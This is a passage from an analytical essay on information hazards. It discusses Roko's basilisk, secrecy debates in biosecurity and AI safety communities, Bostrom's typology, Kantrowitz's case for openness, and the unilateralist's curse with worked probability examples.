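Other LessWrong users mostly rejected the argument. Once the AI exists, people have already helped or failed to help, so torturing them would use up resources and gain it nothing. Some theories of rational choice do tell an agent to carry out threats and promises even after they can no longer pay off, because agents who can predict this about each other can cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma. But someone who reasons this way won't necessarily give in to blackmail, and threatening a person who won't give in is pointless. The threat would also require the two sides to know and trust each other to a degree that seems impossible when one of them doesn't exist yet. These objections come from LessWrong users rather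 than a survey of decision theorists, but a defender of the argument would still have to explain why the AI would carry out torture that gains it nothing.

Roko thought the danger posed by the basilisk was a reason not to build the kind of AI that Yudkowsky then had in mind. Later critics often described the basilisk instead as a way of frightening people into donating to AI research.

Yudkowsky called Roko an idiot, deleted the post and banned the subject for several years. IFLScience's *Roko's Basilisk* quotes the exchange, which includes a second-hand claim that an unnamed person at MIRI, then under an earlier name, had terrible nightmares about the idea. Yudkowsky later wrote that he had not believed the argument was correct. He was shocked that somebody who thought he had discovered an idea that would get its readers tortured had promptly put it on the public internet.

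The ban had the opposite of its intended effect. According to LessWrong, it drew attention to the topic from outside websites, where some people assumed that Yudkowsky had banned the argument because LessWrong's users accepted it. The users could do little to correct this misconception because they weren't allowed to discuss the argument on their own site. Articles such as The Conversation's *Elon Musk, Grimes, and the philosophical thought experiment that brought them together* eventually brought the idea to readers with no interest in decision theory.

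This ban was unusually conspicuous, so it doesn't show that suppression always backfires. One participant in a later LessWrong discussion pointed out that moderators on other sites routinely remove material without anyone noticing. His example was a Reddit forum on technology, where a program deleted every post about the carmaker Tesla for over a year before users found out. Yudkowsky, by contrast, rebuked Roko in public and partly in capital letters, so every reader knew there was something to look for.

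The basilisk also fits Bostrom's definition badly, because if the argument fails, no true information exposes its readers to punishment. The existence of a frightening argument is still a true fact, and learning about it can upset people, so it may be a psychological reaction hazard for a few of them. The better-documented harm was to LessWrong's reputation, and it came mainly from the ban.

### Sharing and silence in biosecurity

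In biology the feared harm is much more concrete, and the complaints about secrecy are correspondingly harder to judge. Crawford and colleagues wrote their post partly because they were frustrated with effective altruists who cried "Info hazard!" to end a conversation. Such people often couldn't explain their reasons, since the reasons might also be hazardous, and they sometimes objected to discussing facts that were already public. The post sets the risks of sharing beside those of secrecy:

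| Risks of sharing | Risks of secrecy |
|---|---|
| A malicious or careless person gets a new idea | Researchers can't build on each other's work |
| A malicious or careless person gets the details of a known idea | Nobody stops dangerous work, because nobody hears about it |
| Harmless information becomes dangerous as technology improves | People who each do one step don't see what they are making |
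| A poor presentation leads people to dismiss a good idea | Talented people and funders avoid the field |
| | An attempt at suppression attracts attention |

Some of the entries correspond to real cases. In 1997, New Zealand refused permission to use a rabbit virus for pest control, and farmers apparently smuggled it in and released it anyway. They thought the authorities were too cautious, and no terrorists or states were involved. A case from 1972 illustrates the opposite risk, that if researchers keep quiet about their plans, nobody outside will know to object. A graduate student mentioned that her laboratory might use an animal tumor virus to carry bacterial DNA into mammalian cells. Another scientist heard about the plan and warned the student's supervisor, and the laboratory then considered dangers it had not fully thought through.

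The third risk of sharing, that information may become dangerous after it is published, is perhaps the hardest to manage. Scientists published the smallpox genome when nobody could build a virus from a sequence. A reviewer who considered only what people could do with the genome at the time would have approved its publication. DNA synthesis has since become cheap, and no one can now withdraw the genome.

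Gregory Lewis, lead author of the article on information hazards in biotechnology, agreed with much of the post but disputed its explanation for the silence. He replied that the main reason for discretion is often, perhaps usually, that a newcomer's clumsy public proposal can discredit a good idea or antagonize officials whose support it needs, even if an attacker would learn nothing from it. He described biosecurity as an old field with powerful interests and delicate politics, and said he knew people who had worked on global health security for longer than he had been alive.

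One of the post's authors answered that people had shut down several of her conversations about disease by raising infohazards, even when she was careful. She thought many of them understood the word better than the biology. The two accounts are compatible, since Lewis was describing professional meetings and she was describing social gatherings of effective altruists. But if Lewis is right, relaxing the rules on information hazards would open up the field less than its critics hope, because much of the silence has other causes.

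### Newcomers without feedback

The most detailed complaint from inside the field is *How can we improve Infohazard Governance in EA Biosecurity?*, a 2023 post by a researcher on a scholarship from Open Philanthropy, a large funder of work on catastrophic risks. She wrote that Open Philanthropy effectively controlled who could build up the community, that its staff were more cautious than many experts, and that they had too little time to explain their judgments. As a result, she argued, newcomers couldn't learn those judgments by watching the staff, or tell when they were wrong. Her account is more credible because she was criticizing her own funder, but she saw the field mainly as a junior grantee.

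She argued that the result is deference. A colleague told her that junior people fixate on a few projects that everyone regards as safe to think about, chiefly protective equipment and ultraviolet lamps that disinfect the air. She worked on protective equipment herself and used its cost to show how hard it is to argue for. Powered respirators for 1 percent of the world's population, or 80 million people, would cost $40 billion at $500 each. They last about five years, so a permanent stockpile would cost around $8 billion a year before storage. To justify that expense, advocates have to explain what kind of pandemic would make ordinary masks inadequate, which they aren't supposed to discuss.

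A reader with experience of policy work thought the problem was smaller than this. The reader argued that most politicians don't calculate expected harm, so an advocate can usually rely on the least dangerous justification available. The risk of a natural pandemic is enough to justify stockpiling basic equipment, and the risk of a laboratory accident could justify better equipment. This advice would probably work in many meetings, but the complaint would still be partly right, because officials would hear the most convenient reason rather than the one that persuaded the advocate.

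Other readers described effects on their own choices. One had worked on ultraviolet light partly because its low potential for misuse meant not having to keep track of what to say in public. This reader suspected that work on a more sensitive technology might have been more valuable, and noted that junior researchers who can't publish sensitive work have less to show an employer. Besides leading some people to defer too readily, secrecy leads others to dismiss the subject. A person who runs an effective altruism group reported that members, including biologists and engineers suited to the field, often decide that biological risks are unimportant because nobody can show them the scenarios that worry the experts.

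Some of the post's claims are less well supported. For example, it quotes a mentor who said that unexplained policy advice was already producing a backlash against effective altruists in biosecurity. When a later reader asked for examples, Tessa Alexanian, who has since helped run managed access to the Microsoft protein study, pointed to several published criticisms but said she would call them suspicion or criticism rather than a backlash. The reader doubted that these examples were about secrecy.

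### The case for default caution

The post asked for a manual, a person whom newcomers could message with questions, and a private online forum. Something like the manual already existed in Bakerlee and Alexanian's *Info hazard guidance for biosecurity discussions*, which advises reading groups to use well-known historical cases instead of brainstorming new ways of causing harm, and to consult someone before publishing anything sensitive. Chris Bakerlee worked on biosecurity at Open Philanthropy, so the guidance gives outsiders some of the reasoning they complained of not hearing. Its list of topics that seem safe, such as the mousepox and horsepox papers, should spare beginners some anxiety.

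Its main argument is that early disclosure exposes the world to a hazard for longer. Its example is a new weapon design that accounts for 5 percent of the risk of a biological catastrophe over the next 30 years and would otherwise become public in ten years. Publishing it today would expose the world to it for 30 years instead of 20, or 50 percent longer. Bakerlee and Alexanian conclude that this could add 2.5 percentage points to the total risk, which is correct only if the design has a 5 percent chance of causing a catastrophe by itself. If it accounts for 5 percent of a total risk of, say, 10 percent, publishing it early adds 0.25 percentage points. That would still be a very large harm from one conversation, but the example also assumes that the conversation makes the idea common knowledge, which few conversations do.

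They also answer the objection that someone else will soon reveal any dangerous idea. Darwin thought of natural selection about 20 years before Alfred Russel Wallace did, although the idea seemed obvious to others once they heard it. If dangerous ideas can also take that long to be rediscovered, staying silent can delay their release by many years. But one famous case isn't enough to establish how long rediscovery usually takes, and far more people now work in biology.

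Bakerlee and Alexanian reply "Agreed, it's awful" to the complaint that such norms stunt people's understanding, and they expect even the best possible balance to frustrate people. Alexanian has said that she respects critics on both sides. Some want stricter, more formal rules and think that warning beginners about information hazards may itself make them curious. Others think the guidance encourages too much deference. The researcher who wrote the 2023 post had a narrower objection, that the advice was meant for reading groups and didn't tell her what she could put in a blog post or ask a language model. She had also worried that her post about infohazards might itself be an infohazard.

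### A philosopher's request for details

David Thorstad, a philosopher at Vanderbilt University, encountered this secrecy as an outsider while writing a series of blog posts arguing that biology may pose less risk of human extinction than many effective altruists suppose. He reports that he asked senior people in the movement, including some who worked on biosecurity, what the danger was so that he could state their case accurately. They told him that the details were an information hazard. He suggested that they ask a leading government health agency, or even the CIA, for an independent assessment of their concerns, and they refused that too. One said they understood why Thorstad couldn't believe a claim that nobody would argue for in detail, and that they could live with his disbelief.

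Only Thorstad's side of these conversations is public. The people he asked may have had a good reason not to give a list of weaknesses to a blogger who planned to write about them. Their refusal to involve an intelligence agency is harder to explain as a precaution against terrorists, since such agencies are practiced at keeping secrets. Some may have feared that a government would use the ideas, or they may not have known whom to approach.

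The refusal is weak evidence either way for someone in Thorstad's position, because an expert with a sound but dangerous argument would give him the same answer as an expert with a mistaken one. He can reasonably remain unconvinced, but he can't treat their silence as proof that they have no argument. If the experts want his support, or public money, they will need a way for someone both sides trust to check the argument.

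### Eleven anonymous experts

People with long experience also disagree about secrecy. *Anonymous answers*, published by the career-advice organization 80,000 Hours, collects eleven experts' views on information hazards in biosecurity. All are at least midway through their careers. They include government policymakers, grantmakers and researchers, and only some identify as effective altruists. 80,000 Hours chose people it considered trustworthy and offered them anonymity so that they would speak candidly.

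Four of the eleven clearly wanted more openness. One had found it surprisingly difficult, when entering the field, even to learn what problem the field was trying to solve. Another said that having information withheld caused more trouble than handling secrets did, especially for junior staff, who couldn't work out what to prioritize and became demoralized. This expert also thought that a few people had gained a lot of power by controlling sensitive information, and that they made too many mistakes, where the expert could check their reasoning, to deserve that much trust.

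At the other extreme, one expert wanted public disclosure only when absolutely necessary, because acknowledging that some harm is possible can reveal the most dangerous information of all. The expert gave the example of the atomic bomb, and said that its possibility was among the most closely guarded secrets of the early 1940s. This is a poor example, since popular science writers had been discussing atomic bombs for years. The argument could still hold for a biological weapon that nobody outside the field has thought of.

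Several disagreements were about what would tempt an attacker. One expert who favored openness thought the real danger was dramatic stories about killing a billion people from a garage, and that describing the expense, the years of work and the likelihood of getting caught would put people off. On this view, keeping the obstacles secret leaves those stories unchallenged. This is plausible for a lone attacker with little training, but a government with money and trained staff would be less discouraged and might find an accurate list of obstacles useful.

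The same expert gave the most concrete example of secrecy obstructing a defense. People who check DNA orders need to know which sequences are dangerous, but the government gives them only some of the sequences it believes could cause harm. A company might then fill an order that officials would have recognized as a threat. Another expert, who worked in government, thought academics needed a safe way to pass on what they discovered. Solving either problem means getting information to particular people, which doesn't require anyone to publish more or less.

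Others described discretion that had little to do with hazards. One said that people often avoid accusing a country of having a biological weapons program because they hope to work with that country later. This supports Lewis's claim that outsiders overestimate how much of the silence comes from fear of misuse. Because 80,000 Hours picked the experts, their answers may not represent what most experts think. But they do show that a newcomer who defers to experts on secrecy will get different advice depending on whom she asks.

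### How secrecy can go wrong in AI safety

Beren Millidge, a machine-learning researcher, went further than most of the biosecurity critics. In 2023, he wrote that he had joined the alignment community believing in secrecy about dangerous ideas but changed his mind after seeing how people practiced it. He accepted that real infohazards exist, and that anyone who discovers how to train models a hundred times faster should generally keep quiet. But he described several ways in which the incentives around secrecy distort judgment.

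One problem with secrecy is a lack of criticism. If a researcher keeps an idea to herself because it might speed up AI, nobody can tell her that it is wrong. She can't easily tell by thinking about it either, because many clever ideas in machine learning fail when someone tries them and some unpromising ones succeed. People in the alignment community often don't test their ideas, since testing takes a lot of effort and they would rather not advance AI, so they go on believing that the ideas are powerful.

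They may also fail to discover that the idea is old. Searching the literature is tedious, and there seems little point in doing it for an idea they have decided not to pursue. Millidge says that people often told him they had thought of something extremely dangerous, and that when they later shared it with him, he recognized a method that had been published years earlier and had produced mixed results. Even an idea that doesn't appear in the literature may not be new, because academics rarely publish failures and several doctoral students may have already tried and abandoned it.

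Status makes this worse, because someone who claims to have a dangerous secret appears both brilliant and responsible, and faces no consequences if the claim is false, since nobody ever sees the idea. Access to secrets also marks rank within an organization. Millidge compares the situation to a market in which nobody can bet against an overpriced stock. A cynical leader could defend a bad decision by claiming the reasons are too dangerous to share, or use the secrecy rules to keep employees from telling each other about mistreatment.

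He also thinks secrecy slows progress in the field. In his view, it suits a picture of science in which a lone genius solves the problem, but most fields advance because many people build on each other's results. He thinks sharing ideas only within a trusted circle doesn't help enough, because the circle will be too busy to review everything and most good ideas will come from outside it. Researchers trying to make AI more powerful share their work freely, so he thinks secrecy among safety researchers slows safety work relative to theirs.

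These mechanisms are plausible, and the one about unoriginal ideas rests on cases Millidge says he saw. But he names no idea, person or organization, so readers can't check the cases or tell how many secrets were worth keeping. The ideas people eventually shared with him may also have been the less dangerous ones. An organization could test his claim by having an independent researcher review ideas its staff withheld several years ago and count how many were new, correct and still unknown to others.

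Millidge would accept that an idea is an infohazard only with strong evidence that it improves AI by more than a typical conference paper, works on real systems at scale, is not already known, and has no value for safety. This standard would prevent most false alarms. But it would also require someone to build and test a dangerous method, which might then leak, before deciding to hide it, and an equivalent rule in biology would be reckless.

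### Secrets between colleagues at MIRI

One answer to the loss of criticism is to keep secrets from the public but not from colleagues. *A quick list of some problems in AI alignment as a field* describes the ideal as a single organization where the best researchers can talk freely with each other, and criticizes MIRI for falling short of it. An account by a former MIRI researcher suggests that, for a time, even MIRI's own staff didn't talk freely with each other.

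Jessica Taylor's *My experience at and around MIRI and CFAR* (2021) describes her work there from 2015 to 2017. CFAR, the Center for Applied Rationality, was a closely connected group that ran workshops. By 2017, a year before MIRI announced its nondisclosure policy, its leaders had come to expect human-level AI sooner, and many researchers were working on secret projects. Taylor and others were told not to ask colleagues what they were working on, because a colleague with a secret project might have to reveal that it existed. Instead, they were to tell an executive about their own work, and the executive could connect people with similar projects. People also discouraged Taylor from writing a blog post estimating when advanced AI would arrive, because they thought discussing the question seriously would make it arrive sooner.

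In October 2017, Taylor had a psychotic episode and spent time in a psychiatric hospital. She thinks her surroundings contributed to it. After more than a year of being encouraged to believe that a blog post might help destroy the world, she writes, it is not surprising that she came to believe her own thoughts could do so. She also says that she had used psychedelic drugs to try to deal with other mental problems. Her follow-up, *Occupational Infohazards*, responds to a comment that blamed the influence of one particular person instead and received far more votes than her original post. The votes don't establish why she became ill, and her own account can't separate the effect of secrecy from everything else that was happening to her.

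Her description of the rules is stronger evidence than her explanation of the illness, because former colleagues could have contradicted what she said about the rules. A reply from MIRI's side accepted that she was truthfully reporting her experiences as she remembered them.

Several readers thought it absurd to keep secrets from coworkers whom MIRI had hired because they took the dangers of AI seriously. Another reader replied that such rules are completely ordinary in military and intelligence work. People with security clearances may discuss a classified project only with those who need to know, and sometimes can't admit it exists. Someone also suggested that some MIRI researchers had preferred to say nothing because it was simpler than working out what they could safely say.

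Taylor answered that the rule had been compulsory and had protected almost nothing. It hid only which people currently had secret projects, she argued, and nobody could work out how to build an advanced AI from that. MIRI could have let them say "I'm working on something secret" without giving details. She inferred that the rule's real purpose was to isolate and control people.

Her alternative seems better, since it would have kept the projects secret while interfering much less with ordinary conversation. The inference about motives is weaker, because anxious people often adopt stricter rules than they need. The comparison with intelligence agencies shows that MIRI's rule wasn't bizarre, but it doesn't show that the rule was useful. Those agencies expect enemies to recruit their staff, and they have trained officials to decide what counts as secret.

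### What researchers say when somebody asks them

Surveys can reach people who would never write a blog post about secrecy. Two large surveys have asked working scientists about dangerous research and publication, but they sampled whole professions rather than the communities described above.

The National Research Council and the American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS) published the first survey in 2009. They sent it to 10,000 AAAS members in the life sciences, and about 16 percent completed it. Roughly 15 percent of respondents said they had voluntarily changed their behavior because they worried about misuse. Some had decided against a project or a collaboration, and some had held back results. Most respondents preferred self-governance by scientists, such as codes of conduct, to new government regulation.

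The low response rate leaves the real proportion very uncertain. If nobody who ignored the survey had changed anything, the figure for the whole sample would be about 2.4 percent. It could be higher than 15 percent if people who keep quiet about their research are also reluctant to answer questions about it. Either way, the survey shows that some biologists were censoring themselves years before most of them could have heard of information hazards, but its results can't establish whether the work they gave up was actually dangerous.

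Baobao Zhang and colleagues (2021) surveyed researchers who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences. Of about 3,000 people they contacted, 524 responded, or 17 percent. Fifty-nine percent of respondents agreed that institutions in the field should review research for possible harms before publishing it. The researchers answered in the autumn of 2019, when OpenAI was still withholding the largest version of GPT-2 and its critics were complaining loudly. People who cared about ethics may have been more willing to take part, so support among all researchers could have been lower. Still, the result suggests that the most vocal critics may not have represented the field as a whole.

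Agreeing to a review also doesn't mean agreeing to secrecy, since a reviewer may recommend publication. A researcher could share all of Millidge's objections to untested claims of danger and still want somebody to look at a paper before it goes online. The reviewer could even supply some of the criticism that Millidge says secret ideas never get.

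## Does the typology justify too much secrecy?

Critics of secrecy in biosecurity and AI safety complain about people who say "info hazard" to end a conversation. The closing discussion of Bostrom's paper offers little support for using the term this way, though the paper may be partly to blame because it supplied the term.

### What Bostrom recommends

Bostrom writes that the best response to an information hazard is often to do nothing. The benefits of information may be so large that, even with every hazard counted, people invest too little in finding and spreading it. He adds that the dangers of ignorance are often greater than those of knowledge.

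When a hazard does call for action, secrecy is only one option. People can put less effort into a line of research, add the facts that a misleading half-truth leaves out, or present the information differently. Policy can also remove a hazard, as when publicly funded health care removes the problem of customers who know more about their health than their insurers do. Bostrom warns that restrictions on information have often served special interests.

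Bostrom outlines two opposed policies. Under the first, universities would give up their unquestioning commitment to the pursuit of truth, and society would decide which fields to promote, which to leave alone and which to hold back. Scholars tend to favor their own fields, so less prejudiced outsiders would help make these decisions. Under the second, people would stay committed to free inquiry because of its past benefits and the dangers of controlling it. Its supporters can admit that some truths do harm and still think openness is better on balance.

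Bostrom doesn't choose between the two, but he suggests that perhaps the strongest reason for uncompromising openness is itself an information hazard, specifically a norm hazard. On this view, norms of truth-seeking and honest reporting are valuable and fragile, and each convenient exception could make the next easier to excuse. One entry on his list is therefore a reason not to act on many of the others. However, he gives no evidence that these norms are so fragile, and universities have long accepted exceptions such as anonymous reviewing without abandoning the pursuit of truth.

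In a footnote, Bostrom says he hopes to address some of the policy questions in a companion paper. He later addressed part of the subject in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*, where he judges that the short-term effects of greater openness are mostly good for society. He finds the long-term effects harder to assess, partly because the answer may depend on how much weight one gives to future generations.

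### The breadth of the label

Almost any truth fits at least one of Bostrom's types. Thieves can use a bus timetable to learn when a platform will be crowded, a rival company can use it to plan its routes, and a traveler can be disappointed to learn from it that the last bus has gone. If both a timetable and the genome of a deadly virus are information hazards, the label alone isn't enough to decide whether to publish either of them.

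Suppose 1 percent of research findings should stay secret, and that all of these fit one of Bostrom's types, but so do 90 percent of the other findings. Someone who learns that a finding fits a type should raise her estimate of the probability that it should stay secret from 1 percent to about 1.1 percent. If she withholds every finding that fits, she will be wrong about 99 times in 100.

A defender of Bostrom can answer that he never meant the label to settle whether information should be kept secret. The EA Forum entry on information hazards also leaves open how far people should suppress them, saying that it depends on moral views, such as whether knowledge is good in itself, and on what suppression would achieve. Similarly, a doctor who refused to prescribe any drug with a long list of side effects would be misusing the list. But those lists usually say how common each side effect is,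 while Bostrom's typology doesn't say how common each harm is.

The LessWrong post *Infohazard is a predominantly conflict-theoretic concept* argues that cases of harmful information are easier to find where people's interests conflict, and that most of Bostrom's types involve such a conflict. Game theory supports this, since more information does no harm in a team whose members share a goal. People who call a fact hazardous should therefore be able to say whose interests it threatens. If the bus timetable helps a rival company, for instance, the first company loses but passengers may gain.

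### A list with only one side

Bostrom describes 27 harmful effects of knowledge in detail but gives no matching list of the harms of ignorance. A reader who consults only his table will find many reasons to withhold a fact and none to publish it. A commenter on *Thoughts on The Weapon of Openness*, an EA Forum post about a 1989 essay, suspected that writers had cataloged the reasons against openness more fully than the reasons for it.

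At least one later list has the same imbalance. *We summarized the top info hazard articles* divides the biological risks of sharing by whether the recipient is malicious or careless, and whether the recipient gains an idea or the details of how to carry it out. It gives "risks of secrecy" a single entry, under a heading for less concrete categories, whereas Crawford and colleagues had listed five such risks.

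Bostrom could reply that he was correcting an imbalance, because universities already praised knowledge without reservation. A guide to poisonous mushrooms doesn't need a chapter on edible ones. This is a fair defense of the paper, but it works less well for the paper's later readers. People who buy a mushroom guide already know that food is good for them, whereas a newcomer to biosecurity may hear about the dangers of sharing information long before hearing about the harms of secrecy.

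The harms of secrecy are also harder to see. If terrorists use a published method, investigators may be able to trace it to a paper and blame whoever approved it. If a reviewer blocks a paper that would have led to a treatment, the patients who die will never know that she could have helped them. A reviewer who wants to avoid blame will therefore withhold too much, even if she doesn't know Bostrom's typology. A list of the harms of ignorance would at least remind her to look for them. It could include the botulinum case, in which withholding a gene sequence made it harder to correct a mistaken claim of danger.

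### Claims that nobody can check

Someone who claims that a hazard exists has a reason not to explain it if the explanation would spread it. Others then can't tell whether the claim is sound, as Thorstad found when he asked biosecurity experts for details. *Strong Infohazard Norms Lead To Predictable Failure Modes* (2023), Millidge's essay on AI safety, describes researchers who kept ideas secret without learning that the ideas were old or didn't work.

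Governments had this problem long before anyone used the word "infohazard". *Security Classification of Information*, a study of American secrecy rules, describes officials who claim inside knowledge they won't share, even with most members of Congress. They say anyone with that knowledge would agree with them, so everyone else has to accept their judgment. The study warns that this can damage the government's credibility and efficiency, and mentions needless secrecy about radioactive fallout from nuclear tests in the 1950s and 1960s.

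The best reply is that a person with a dangerous idea can share it with a few people without making it public. She can explain it to an independent reviewer, publish a version without the dangerous details, or set a date for reconsidering the decision. The managed access system for the Microsoft protein study works partly this way. Even the more restrictive of Bostrom's two policies would involve outsiders. So a claim of danger can justify withholding an answer from a stranger, but it rarely justifies preventing everyone outside the group from checking that answer.

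Each outside reviewer is another person who might leak the secret, and the people who know enough to judge it often belong to the same small field and share its assumptions. An obscure field may have no suitable reviewers. These problems are reasons to choose reviewers carefully, but they don't make an unchecked claim more likely to be true.

### Who gains from secrets

Kantrowitz (1989), in *The Weapon of Openness*, argued that people with access to secrets have a personal interest in keeping them. Academic scientists advance by publishing, while people in secret organizations advance by pleasing their superiors and gain status from access to deeper secrets. Kantrowitz wrote that this access is the main source of power for many of them, so it isn't surprising that they consider publication dangerous. Bostrom quotes this passage in his closing discussion.

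Kantrowitz also thought that secrecy slows technical progress by protecting what he called "cherished" errors, mistakes that powerful people can't admit without losing money or prestige. An outsider can attack such a mistake at a conference or in a journal if the science is open, but in a secret project the dispute becomes a political contest, which whoever has more influence usually wins. He cited an American executive order of 1982 that forbade officials from classifying information to hide crimes, inefficiency or embarrassment, and he read its list of forbidden reasons as a guide to how people abuse secrecy.

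His proposal was fairly modest. He accepted some military secrets, such as the positions of submarines, and thought secrecy could work well briefly in wartime, before people learned to exploit it. In peacetime, he wanted governments to fund open research alongside their secret programs, so that the public could judge projects like missile defense. He also admitted that researchers, including himself, have a strong bias toward openness. Self-interest can distort judgment on both sides, since a scientist who insists on publishing may want the credit. Such a motive doesn't show that either side is wrong, but it is a reason not to let either decide alone.

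The LessWrong post *My Mental Model of Infohazards* makes a more radical argument. It holds that secrets shared by more than one person eventually get out, and that nothing can be very dangerous once everyone knows how it works. It concludes that a secret known only to a few is just a "power play", and that anyone who knows it should warn the government and then tell the public. The second premise is hard to accept. If everyone knew how to make a nuclear weapon from household materials, as in Yudkowsky's thought experiment, cities would be in much greater danger than if only a few people knew. Even a temporary secret could give defenders time to prepare.

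*Thoughts on The Weapon of Openness*, by a writer who signs as Will, is sympathetic to Kantrowitz but notes that he offers few examples and fewer sources. Will also points out that private companies usually develop products in secret, yet don't seem to decay as Kantrowitz's argument predicts. This may be because customers abandon a company whose products fail, while a secret government project may have no such test. Aftergood (2006), in *The Limits of Transparency*, describes another objection, from a book by Kristin Lord, who argues that information about other countries' military strength can reveal weaknesses and encourage the strong to attack the weak.

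Gregory Lewis, a biosecurity researcher, gave the most detailed reply in the comments on Will's post. He agreed that secrecy has costs but said that listing them can't show how much secrecy is best. As in his article on biotechnology, he favored disclosing information in whatever way helps good actors most relative to bad ones, which often means publishing it openly. Overall, he thought the norms of security services "tend closer to the mark" than academic norms.

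Lewis supported this view with examples of successful secrecy and one of harmful openness. American codebreakers had probably discovered an important method of attacking ciphers years before it appeared in public research. Lewis also said that discretion by Szilard and others helped give the Manhattan Project a decisive lead, and that American warnings prompted al-Qaeda's interest in biological weapons. The historical records only partly support these last two claims.

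Lewis and Will eventually agreed that the main uncertainty was whether the harm from secrecy keeps growing. Suppose a secret program produces 10 units of benefit a year. If secrecy does a steady 4 units of harm a year, the program can stay secret indefinitely and remain worthwhile. But if the harm is 1 unit in the first year and rises by 1 each year, it exceeds the benefit from the eleventh year onward, and after 19 years the total harm equals the total benefit. Lewis pointed out that some secret organizations have lasted for decades without obviously getting worse. This is only weak evidence that decay isn't inevitable, because secret organizations can also hide their failures.

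Lewis's argument does not show that a community of volunteers should adopt the norms of a security service. Intelligence agencies have legal powers and, at least in democracies, some supervision by judges or legislators. A group that copies only their secrecy takes on most of the drawbacks that Kantrowitz describes without having those powers or that supervision.

### Waiting when publication can't be undone

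A researcher who withholds a finding can still publish it later, but she can't make people forget it once she has published it. This is a good reason for caution when she doesn't yet know how dangerous the finding is, as a commenter on the Kantrowitz post noted.

Suppose a researcher has a finding that, if published, has a 90 percent chance of bringing a benefit of 20 and a 10 percent chance of doing harm of 100. Publishing now is worth 8 on average, so it seems better than permanent secrecy. But if waiting a year would reduce the benefit to 19 and reveal for certain whether the finding is dangerous, she could wait and publish only if it is safe. That plan is worth 17.1 on average, more than twice as much as publishing now.

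Waiting a year helps only if the researcher learns something in that time. If she learns nothing and publishes anyway, she has delayed the benefits and gained nothing. Secrecy can itself prevent learning, because the people who could test the danger may not hear about the finding. Delay can also do irreversible harm during an epidemic, and silence can reveal a secret, as it did when Flerov noticed that physics papers were missing. The case for caution is therefore strongest when someone has a plan for reducing the uncertainty and a date for deciding whether to publish.

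### The unilateralist's curse

People can release too much information even when none of them has a selfish motive. In *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) imagine scientists who accidentally create a form of HIV that spreads through the air. News of it could help people develop defenses or build a weapon. Most of the group think publication is too risky, but the most optimistic member disagrees and mentions the discovery at a conference, making the decision for everyone.

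Suppose that release would do more harm than good, and that each of ten people independently has a 10 percent chance of wrongly judging it safe. All ten judge correctly with a probability of 0.9¹⁰, or 35 percent. At least one of them therefore releases the information 65 percent of the time, although each is right nine times in ten. In general, if each of *N* people makes this mistake with probability *p*, the chance of release is:

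1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*

If each of 100 people independently has a 1 percent chance of wrongly releasing a piece of information, there is a 63 percent chance that at least one of them will release it. *Horsepox synthesis* (Lewis 2018) asked whether this problem, known as the unilateralist's curse, explained why one team had made horsepox.

The problem extends beyond scientists. In 1859, many people could have introduced wild rabbits to Australia, but it took only one landowner who thought a few would do little harm. In the late 1970s, the magazine *The Progressive* published the mechanism of the hydrogen bomb, which four governments were thought to know and had kept secret. Bostrom and colleagues say it may be too soon to judge whether publishing it was a mistake. The unilateralist's curse alone can't settle the question, because it implies that people release too many harmful things on average,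 not that any particular release was harmful.

Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity", under which people in this position should become less willing to act alone. They could first discuss the evidence with each other, but that may be impossible if the dispute is over whether to share the information. They could also vote or defer to an existing institution. Someone who can't consult the others can imagine how they would vote. Bostrom and colleagues advise her to "comply in action, defy in thought", so she can keep her opinion and change only her behavior.

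She can also consider that her choice matters only if nobody else releases the information. In that case the others have probably judged it harmful, so she may have overlooked something. *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* works out what happens if everyone reasons this way. If there are 15 scientists whose first impressions are right 75 percent of the time, and a paper is equally likely to be useful or harmful, then in one equilibrium a scientist with a favorable impression publishes only about 15 percent of the time. By the post's formulas, a harmful paper then appears about 43 percent of the time, compared with 99 percent if all the scientists follow their first impressions. But about 18 percent of useful papers never appear. A majority vote would be wrong less than 2 percent of the time.

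### When anyone can object

The same arithmetic applies to vetoes. Suppose ten reviewers must all approve a harmless paper, and each independently has a 10 percent chance of wrongly objecting. At least one will object, and so block the paper, 65 percent of the time. Bostrom and colleagues include this case in their definition of the curse and call it formally equivalent to the first. *The Unilateralist’s Curse, An Explanation* gives the example of a grant that nine fund managers support and one blocks.

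The table compares four rules for ten people who each make either mistake 10 percent of the time:

| Who decides | Harmful work released | Harmless work blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Anyone can release it | 65% | Almost never |
| Anyone can veto it | Almost never | 65% |
| One designated person | 10% | 10% |
| At least six must approve | About 0.01% | About 0.2% |

People often cite the unilateralist's curse as a reason for secrecy, but it is equally a reason not to let one worried colleague stop a project. If custom lets anyone end a discussion by calling something an infohazard, each person in effect has a veto, and the most pessimistic person decides for everyone.

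A veto might still be better than letting anyone release, because a harmful release can be much worse than a blocked paper. Suppose that 10 papers in 1,000 are harmful. If anyone can release a paper, about 6.5 of the harmful ones will appear. If anyone can veto a paper, the group will block about 645 harmless ones. The veto is then better only if a harmful release is more than 99 times as bad as blocking a harmless paper. That could easily be true of a method for causing a pandemic, but it is hard to believe about most machine learning research. With the same numbers, a vote does better than a veto unless a harmful release is more than 400,000 times as bad as blocking a harmless paper.

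### When people share the same mistake

These results assume that people make their mistakes independently, but colleagues who read the same papers and admire the same experts often don't. A commenter on the LessWrong post *The unilateralist's curse is mostly good* imagines a population in which 90 percent of people take their opinion from one guru. Acting against the guru would then look unilateral, even if the other 10 percent, who follow many different teachers, all think he is wrong.

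Shared opinions make the curse milder, but they also make voting, its best remedy, much less effective. Suppose that the ten people in the earlier example all adopt one adviser's opinion half the time and judge independently otherwise, and that the adviser makes each kind of mistake 10 percent of the time. If any one of the ten can release the information, the chance of a harmful release falls from 65 to about 38 percent. The chance that a single veto will block harmless work falls by the same amount. But the chance that they vote to release something harmful rises from about 0.01 percent to 5 percent.

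Junior people in biosecurity report deferring to a few senior experts on what is safe to discuss. If ten of these junior people advise an author against publishing, she may have received only one independent opinion. She would learn more by asking people from different institutions to write down their reasons before they talk to each other.

The choice of voters can also skew a vote. Bostrom and colleagues point out that some people can't undertake a project because they judged it harmful and never developed the necessary skills. A vote among only those who could undertake it excludes these people and favors the project. For similar reasons, a committee of only people who chose careers in preventing misuse might be too cautious.

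### How much conformity

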